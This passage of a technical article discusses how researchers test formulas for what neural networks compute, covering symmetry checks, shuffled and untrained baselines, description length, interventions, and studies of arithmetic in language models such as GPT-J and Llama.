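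The verifier for the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. That account requires the weights to be constant on certain cosets but does not specify their values, so the verifier had to assume the worst case. The representation account does not explain the ReLU step, and Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound from either earlier account alone. All their networks fitted both accounts' descriptions of individual neurons, so a description can be true of every neuron without explaining why the network gets the right answers.

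Choosing the best of many attempts makes a good fit less reliable, but not a proof of this kind. Wu and colleagues ran their search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the best guarantee. The guarantee is valid whatever explanation the program receives, though a bad explanation gives a weaker guarantee.

A high guarantee supports the formula because the limit in the third step is small only when the real weights are close to the idealised ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low guarantee is much weaker evidence against a formula, because the worst-case estimates may have been too pessimistic. The method also gave no meaningful bounds on the loss. On another group, the 60 even permutations of five items, 78% of the networks deviated from the formula.

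### Later work on the dispute

A later proof by He and colleagues supports part of the ρ-set account. It shows that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. For real representations, the neuron's weights on x take the form a·ρ(x)b for two vectors a and b, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes that neurons square their input, and it relies on an approximation to the loss that holds while the logits are small.

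In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the two earlier accounts and call the ρ-set claim essentially equivalent to this form of the weights. This omits the part of the claim that the ρ-sets in trained networks use special vectors b, which the matrices of the representation move to only a few positions, such as five. Any vector has finitely many positions, but a typical one has 120 in S₅, and the weights are then not constant on any coset larger than a single permutation.

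Marchetti and colleagues also show that the trace formula can be exactly right for two-layer networks with polynomial activation functions trained to minimise squared error. If enough neurons specialise in one representation and minimise the loss, their combined output is that representation's trace when the inputs are bare labels. The correct formula for the logits may therefore depend on the activation function and the loss, even when the task and its symmetries stay the same.

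*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* defends the coset explanation by arguing that networks adding modulo a prime use approximate cosets, and that cosets therefore explain both modular addition and permutations. It presents the extension to other groups as a hypothesis to test. Approximate cosets are also a looser definition, which makes accidental matches easier.

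### Built-in and held-back symmetry

If a search is limited to symmetric formulas, every formula it returns will pass a symmetry check, so passing is no evidence that the formula is correct. The constraint helps by reducing the number of formulas to search.

A symmetry check can provide evidence if the search did not use the symmetry. Suppose that of 100 formulas that fit an activation, one is right and 99 are wrong. If the right formula is certain to pass the check and each wrong one has a 5% chance, about five wrong formulas pass along with the right one. A formula that passes therefore has a probability of

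1/(1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

of being right, up from 1%. A second check that was just as strict and fully independent would raise this to about 80%, but two symmetry checks on the same formula are rarely independent.

The 5% pass rate is an assumption and may be too low for short formulas. Of the 73 seven-node functions counted earlier, nine were symmetric under the swap. At that rate, passing the test raises the probability only to about 7.6%. Wrong formulas that already fit a symmetric activation are likely to pass even more often.

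Building the symmetry into an exhaustive search leads to the same probability, because it removes about 94 of the 99 wrong formulas in advance and the right one again competes with about five others. Passing the symmetry check is then not further evidence for a formula. Using the symmetry only as a check after the search takes more computing time, but it can reveal a mistaken assumption. If the best-fitting formulas all fail the check, the activation may not have the symmetry. A search with the symmetry built in would still return its best symmetric formula, and only a poor fit could reveal the problem.

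The check also can't distinguish right formulas from wrong ones if the data used for fitting already contain whole orbits, because any formula that closely fits a symmetric activation on those data is nearly symmetric on them too. For addition modulo 7, one could instead fit the formula to the 21 pairs with a < b and keep the 21 pairs with a > b for the check.

But if you can run the network on the held-back pairs, it is better to compare the formula directly with the activations there. This works even if the activation isn't symmetric, and it also catches formulas that are symmetric but wrong on those pairs. A held-back symmetry is therefore more useful in physics, where new measurements can be expensive or impossible.

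### Searches on shuffled activations and untrained networks

Some guards against spurious formulas don't need a symmetry. One is to shuffle a unit's activations randomly among the inputs and run the same search again. Any formula it finds is spurious, so the best one shows how good a formula can look by chance. This accounts for the number of formulas tried, their fitted constants and their resemblance to one another, without a separate estimate of each.

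The drawback is the extra computation. Suppose the search runs on the real activations and on 19 shuffled copies. If the formula has nothing to do with the activations, the real data will produce the best fit only one time in 20. This is as strict as the symmetry check with a 5% pass rate, but it takes 20 searches. If the researcher also chose the unit because its formula looked good, each shuffled run has to repeat that choice.

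Shuffling also destroys regularities that don't come from learning. Before the ReLU, a neuron in a group-multiplication network adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y. A search could find this sum in any such network, trained or not, but not in shuffled data. Untrained networks are a better comparison because they have the same architecture but random weights. They also produce smooth functions when the inputs are continuous, and smooth functions are easier to match by accident than shuffled values.

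The training runs of Stander and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Early in training, the typical neuron showed no special relation to any subgroup's cosets. This changed rapidly when the network began to answer new pairs correctly, so the network learned the relation during training. But the representations also appeared during training in the runs of Chughtai and colleagues. Comparison with an untrained network can rule out accidents and effects of the architecture, but it can't show which of two descriptions of what the network learned is right.

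### Description length

Description length penalises long formulas and extra constants, which a symmetry check does not. The two can be used together, because the number of errors to count depends on how many of the data points are independent.

The ρ-set formula for S₅ has five slot values, but only their differences affect the logits, and their overall scale merges with the scale of the logits. That leaves three more constants than the trace formula has, or about 30 bits at ten bits each. If the logits are exactly symmetric under multiplication by g and h, only 120 of them are independent. Halving the unexplained variance would then save half a bit per independent logit, or 60 bits in total, which is enough to justify the extra constants. Counting all 1,728,000 logits as independent would make a reduction of just 0.0024% in the unexplained variance enough, so description length would do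 very little to prevent unnecessary constants.

Description length also depends on the library of operators. The trace formula is short if the library includes the representation's matrices, and the formula that counts agreeing slots is short if the library includes a test for equality. Both formulas give the same logits up to a constant, so a preference for one would reflect the library.

### Interventions

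Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing their networks. For example, if the account is right, reversing the sign of every neuron's input should do no harm, because the network relies on whether the parts from x and y cancel, but reversing only one part should do severe harm. The results agreed with the predictions.

Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the coset account in its exact form can't apply. The results were very similar:

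| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both parts | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one part | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

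Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles the logits in the ρ-set formula, because ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2 and the s/2 terms cancel in the sum over neurons. Doubling the logits lowers the loss of any network that already answers nearly every question correctly. Stander and colleagues had observed this drop in loss and considered it especially telling, because the representation account did not predict it.

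Replacing parts of a network with a formula is a more demanding intervention, but it can also mislead. Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights with those of the ρ-set formula in the networks without visible deviations, and the loss fell every time. Chughtai and colleagues had also lowered the loss by replacing the logits with two traces, although their formula generally gives different logits from the ρ-set formula. A lower loss shows that a formula solves the task well, perhaps better than the network does, but not that the network computes it.

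A better test uses a case where the formulas disagree. In the S₃ example, three wrong answers each agree with the correct one in exactly one slot. The trace formula gives all three the same logit, while the ρ-set formula gives one a lower logit than the other two. These logits can distinguish the formulas even though both always choose the correct answer and so have the same accuracy.

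## When the network does not share the symmetry of its task

A strict symmetry constraint can also reject the right formula. If a task is symmetric but the network computes its answers asymmetrically, the search returns a symmetric formula that describes the task better than it describes the network. Researchers can measure how far a network departs from a symmetry before searching for a formula.

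### Splitting a function into a symmetric part and a remainder

Suppose a neuron's activation is f(a, b) = 3a + 2b and the task is addition. Averaging f over the swap of a and b gives its symmetric part, and subtracting that from f leaves a remainder:

- symmetric part: ½(f(a, b) + f(b, a)) = 2.5(a + b)
- remainder: ½(f(a, b) − f(b, a)) = 0.5(a − b)

If a and b are independent and both have variance σ², then f has variance 9σ² + 4σ² = 13σ². The symmetric part has variance 2.5² · 2σ² = 12.5σ², and the remainder has variance 0.5² · 2σ² = 0.5σ². The symmetric part accounts for 12.5/13, or about 96%, of the variance.

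If all the inputs in an orbit are equally likely, the two variances add up to the total for any function and any finite group, and no invariant function has a smaller squared error than the average. A strict search on this neuron would therefore return 2.5(a + b) at best. A user who accepts formulas that explain 95% of the variance would accept it, even though the neuron's weight on a is 1.5 times its weight on b.

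For the swap, the symmetric share of the variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between f(a, b) and f(b, a):

| Activation | ρ | Symmetric share |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 100% |
| 3a + 2b | 0.92 | 96% |
| 2a + b | 0.8 | 90% |
| a | 0 | 50% |
| a − b | −1 | 0% |

The share is 50% for any function of a alone, such as a² or cos(wa), if a and b are independent and have the same distribution.

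Averaging over a large group takes too many runs, but a sample is enough to estimate the symmetric share. The share equals the correlation between f(x) and f(g·x) over random inputs x and random transformations g, including the one that does nothing. A few thousand pairs therefore give a rough estimate, even for the 3,628,800 reorderings of ten inputs. If the output should be equivariant instead of invariant, one undoes the prescribed change to f(g·x) before computing the correlation.

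The 81% of the Pizza formula's variance that the Clock formula can explain is a share of this kind, for independent shifts.

### Why a small remainder can matter

The symmetric share is an average, so it depends on the sampled inputs. The remainder 0.5(a − b) is zero when a equals b and grows with their difference. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9, the symmetric part of 3a + 2b accounts for 99.8% of the variance. If their correlation is −0.9, as when the two numbers nearly add up to a constant, it accounts for only 57%. A symmetric formula that looks almost perfect on the first sample would describe the same neuron poorly on the second.

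A small remainder in the logits can change the answer when the two largest logits are close. If a network answers 27 + 48 correctly and 48 + 27 incorrectly, no swap-symmetric formula for its logits can reproduce both answers.

A formula for the task gives the right answer on every input, so it misdescribes the network wherever the network makes a mistake. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. It got 80.5% right. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large.

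Errors of this size hardly affect the fit, because the correct sums have a standard deviation of about 41. If one answer in ten were off by 10 and the rest were right, the formula a + b would still explain about 99.4% of the variance in the answers.

A network that makes these errors may still have the swap symmetry, since it could make the same mistake in both orders. Addition's other symmetry is that the sum stays the same when k is added to one number and subtracted from the other. A network breaks this symmetry if it gets one pair right and another pair with the same sum wrong.

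### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked for formulas inside GPT-J and two other language models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 77.2% and 98.0% of the additions right. They studied the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token (a word, number or piece of text) and that every layer adds to. For the token of a number a, they fitted this list with weighted sums of nine functions:

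a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, these functions describe a helix, which circles while moving along a line. With four periods, they describe four circles and one line.

The helix respects one symmetry of addition. Adding k to a moves the linear part by a fixed amount and turns each circle by a fixed angle. The same would be true with any periods, so the symmetry does not explain why the network uses these four. They presumably come from decimal notation rather than from addition itself.

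The network also breaks this symmetry in places. In GPT-J, the representations of numbers jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, so three-digit numbers seem to be represented differently from two-digit ones, even though addition works the same way on both sides of 100.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when the researchers decomposed GPT-J's representations into waves. They added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, so the decomposition alone is weak evidence for that period.

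Interventions provide better evidence. When the network is working on 31 + 48, one can replace its representation of 31 with the fitted helix for 57 and measure how much the logit of 105 (57 + 48) increases. In GPT-J, the average increase was 7.21 at the best layer. Inserting the network's own representation of the new number gave 8.34, and a general-purpose fit with nine dimensions gave 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, which makes an accidental match unlikely. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose fit, so it probably leaves out some of the network's information about numbers.

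Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for single neurons models the weighted sum entering a neuron using linear and cosine terms in a, b and a + b. It gives a and b separate coefficients, so it doesn't impose symmetry under swapping them. They fitted it to 4,587 neurons, about 1% of those in GPT-J. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance that these neurons supported.

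They conclude that the models use the Clock method, which combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. In GPT-J, a helix in a + b describes the residual stream well shortly before the answer. But any network that adds correctly must represent the sum somewhere, and they could not isolate the step that creates this helix. The fit was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they think likely uses a modified algorithm.

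### Many separate heuristics

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. It argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of matching answers. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

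They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations, and about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to get the right answers. They then compared each important neuron with a list of patterns, such as a number in a certain range or with a certain remainder. They counted a match if the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern, using a threshold of 0.6. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one pattern. Some of these matches could be accidental, because the threshold is loose and there are many possible ranges and remainders.

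The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds to odd numbers has period 2 and one that responds to numbers ending in 7 has period 10, so the helix formula covers both. The formula should fit the neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 less well. The formula's longest period is 100, so only its linear part distinguishes these results from those between 50 and 80.

Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe respond to only one of the two numbers. The symmetric part of such a neuron holds half the variance, so a strict search would at least fit badly enough to raise suspicion. As with modular addition, the layer as a whole can still be symmetric, so one would also have to measure the symmetric share of the logits.

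### The same problem in symbols, words and code

Rewriting "3 + 5" as a word problem does not change the right answer, so it is also a symmetry of the task. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026) tested whether the heuristic neurons share this symmetry in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama 3 models, with about one, three and eight billion parameters, the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code.

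The models' behaviour is clearly not invariant to how a problem is written. The smallest model solved 21.0% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written in symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code.

For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons by how much they affected the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When they kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, the model added and subtracted nearly as well as before. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

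They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats mostly use the same neurons in different states, not separate mechanisms.

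The recovery rates may be high partly because some of the copied activations already contain the finished answer. These activations come from layer 16 onwards, and a simple classifier could usually read the answer from the residual stream by layer 19. The experiment shows that the failed run can still use these neurons' activations, but not that both formats compute them in the same way.

The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. The researchers assigned every shared neuron to one or more families of patterns, such as ranges of the result, separately in each format. These assignments matched across formats far more often than chance would predict, but only 53.9% of the neurons for addition had exactly the same families in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. A formula for a neuron's response to symbols may therefore need to change for words or code.

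All three papers identified or tested the important components on problems that the model solved correctly. Correct answers necessarily respect the task's symmetries, so this selection tends to hide the asymmetries that cause errors.

### Formulas fitted to a language model's answers

Tan and colleagues did include the errors when they used SymTorch to study Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They asked the model to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and count the ones in a string of six zeros and ones. They then used PySR to search for formulas that fit the model's answers, without using its activations.

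For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but PySR's selection rule preferred another one. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors. For multiplication, the selected formula was

x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)).

This formula is not symmetric under swapping the two numbers. For nearly every three-digit x₀, the extra term changes the product by about 1% or less. The exceptions are 132, 223, 842 and 933. Their sines are very close to 1.66/31.3, so the denominator is almost zero and the term becomes large. The search probably used the sine to fit a few badly wrong answers in its sample, since the model seems unlikely to treat these four numbers specially.

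Requiring swap symmetry would exclude this formula and leave x₀x₁ as the obvious choice. That would remove a probably spurious term, but also any sign that the model makes mistakes.

Counting is a better candidate for a real asymmetry. The right answer does not depend on the order of the digits, but the selected formula contains only the first four of the six, and the correct formula was not on the Pareto front. One can check for asymmetry without a search by running the model on all 64 possible strings and calculating how much of the variance the number of ones explains.

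### Allowing asymmetry at a higher cost

Instead of forbidding asymmetric terms, a search can make them more expensive. Yang and colleagues, whose invariants had raised success rates on systems with exact symmetry, developed a relaxed method for systems where the symmetry is only approximate. They use sparse regression and write the table of coefficients as

W = A + B,

where A contains only combinations that respect the symmetry and B only combinations that break it. The program fits both but penalises B more heavily, so an asymmetric term survives only if it improves the fit enough. They adapted the idea from a method for designing neural networks.

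They tested it on the reaction–diffusion system described earlier, whose rotation symmetry requires the two chemicals, with concentrations u and v, to spread at the same rate, here 0.1. Yang and colleagues broke this symmetry in two ways:

- Unequal spreading: they raised the rate for v to 0.1 + ε.
- An outside influence: they added −εv to the equation for u and −εu to the equation for v.

A strict search can retain only what is left after averaging over rotations. For the unequal rates, averaging leaves a rate of 0.1 + ε/2 for both u and v, and removes the remainder of −ε/2 for u and +ε/2 for v. The outside influence averages to zero, so a strict search is likely to miss it altogether.

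The researchers added 2% noise to the simulated data and compared strict symmetry, relaxed symmetry and no symmetry constraint. As ε grew, the strict version found the right terms much less often. The relaxed version remained competitive and clearly did better than the unconstrained search. An approximately correct symmetry was therefore still useful, as long as the search could depart from it to fit the data.

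This evidence comes from one system, with a known symmetry group and a library that contained the asymmetric terms. Yang and colleagues warn that their strict method gives incorrect results if the user specifies the wrong symmetry.

### Setting the cost

The same idea works in a search over expression trees, because PySR lets the user set how many nodes each operator or variable counts as. SymTorch, for example, counts a sine as three nodes by default. For the swap, one could supply a + b with the normal node count and a − b with a higher one. The square (a − b)² is symmetric, so it should be supplied separately with the normal count.

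With no penalty on asymmetric formulas, they match by accident as often as before, while an infinite penalty makes the constraint strict. The earlier example had 244 false matches. Assuming that nine in 73 candidates are symmetric, as in the count of seven-node functions, about 30 of these matches are symmetric and 214 are not. A penalty that requires asymmetric formulas to fit three bits better leaves about 27 of the 214, for a total of 57 false matches.

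A real asymmetry can easily justify the three-bit penalty. Suppose the complete formula for the neuron 3a + 2b leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, while the symmetric part alone leaves nearly 5%. The asymmetric term then saves about 1.1 bits per independent value. It needs one more constant, which takes roughly ten bits, so the term and its penalty add about 13 bits in total. Twelve independent values are enough to offset them.

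Because activations are plentiful, the exact penalty for breaking the symmetry matters little for an asymmetry of this size. With thousands of independent values, however, even trivial asymmetries will improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Removing the remainder from the activations and seeing whether the network's answers change is then a better guide than raising the penalty.

When data are scarce or noisy, one can calibrate the penalty on asymmetric terms by randomising the asymmetry. For each pair of inputs, one swaps f(a, b) and f(b, a) with probability one half. This preserves the symmetric part of f and gives the antisymmetric part a random sign, so any asymmetric term the search finds is accidental. One can then raise the penalty until such terms rarely appear.

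### The strict fit as a baseline

A strict fit is still useful if one also examines its errors. They have two sources, because the network may be asymmetric and the search may have found a poor formula for the symmetric part. If f̄ is the average of f over the group and s is the formula, then

f − s = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − s).

The first bracket is the network's asymmetry, which one can calculate without any search. The second is the formula's own error.

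One can then search separately for a formula for the remainder. The remainder changes sign when the two variables are swapped, so this search has a symmetry constraint too. In a table with ten values for each variable, the symmetric part has 55 free entries and the remainder has 45. These add up to all 100 entries, so this approach excludes no function and needs no special penalty for asymmetric terms.

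However, splitting a neuron's activation into symmetric and antisymmetric parts can turn one short formula into two longer ones. A neuron that computes ReLU(a − 5) has the symmetric part ½ReLU(a − 5) + ½ReLU(b − 5) and the antisymmetric part ½ReLU(a − 5) − ½ReLU(b − 5). A reader can't tell from either formula alone that the neuron ignores b. For this neuron, a search with no symmetry constraint would find the better description sooner.

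The errors of a baseline formula can be informative. When a + b is used to predict GPT-J's answers, most of the numerical errors are 10 or −10. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the network fails to carry. Answers that are 10 too small should then be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no significant difference. They then found that the strongest wave in the logits of all possible answers most often had period 10, so numbers 10 away from the correct answer also received high logits. The logits also tended to fall as the answers got larger, which would explain why the model's answers are more often too small than too large.

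A strict search could have missed this last pattern. The task is also symmetric under replacing a and b with 99 − a and 99 − b, which changes the correct answer c to 198 − c. This replacement turns an answer that is 10 too small into one that is 10 too large, so a network with this symmetry would make both errors equally often. GPT-J doesn't, and a formula that respects this symmetry cannot reproduce the difference.
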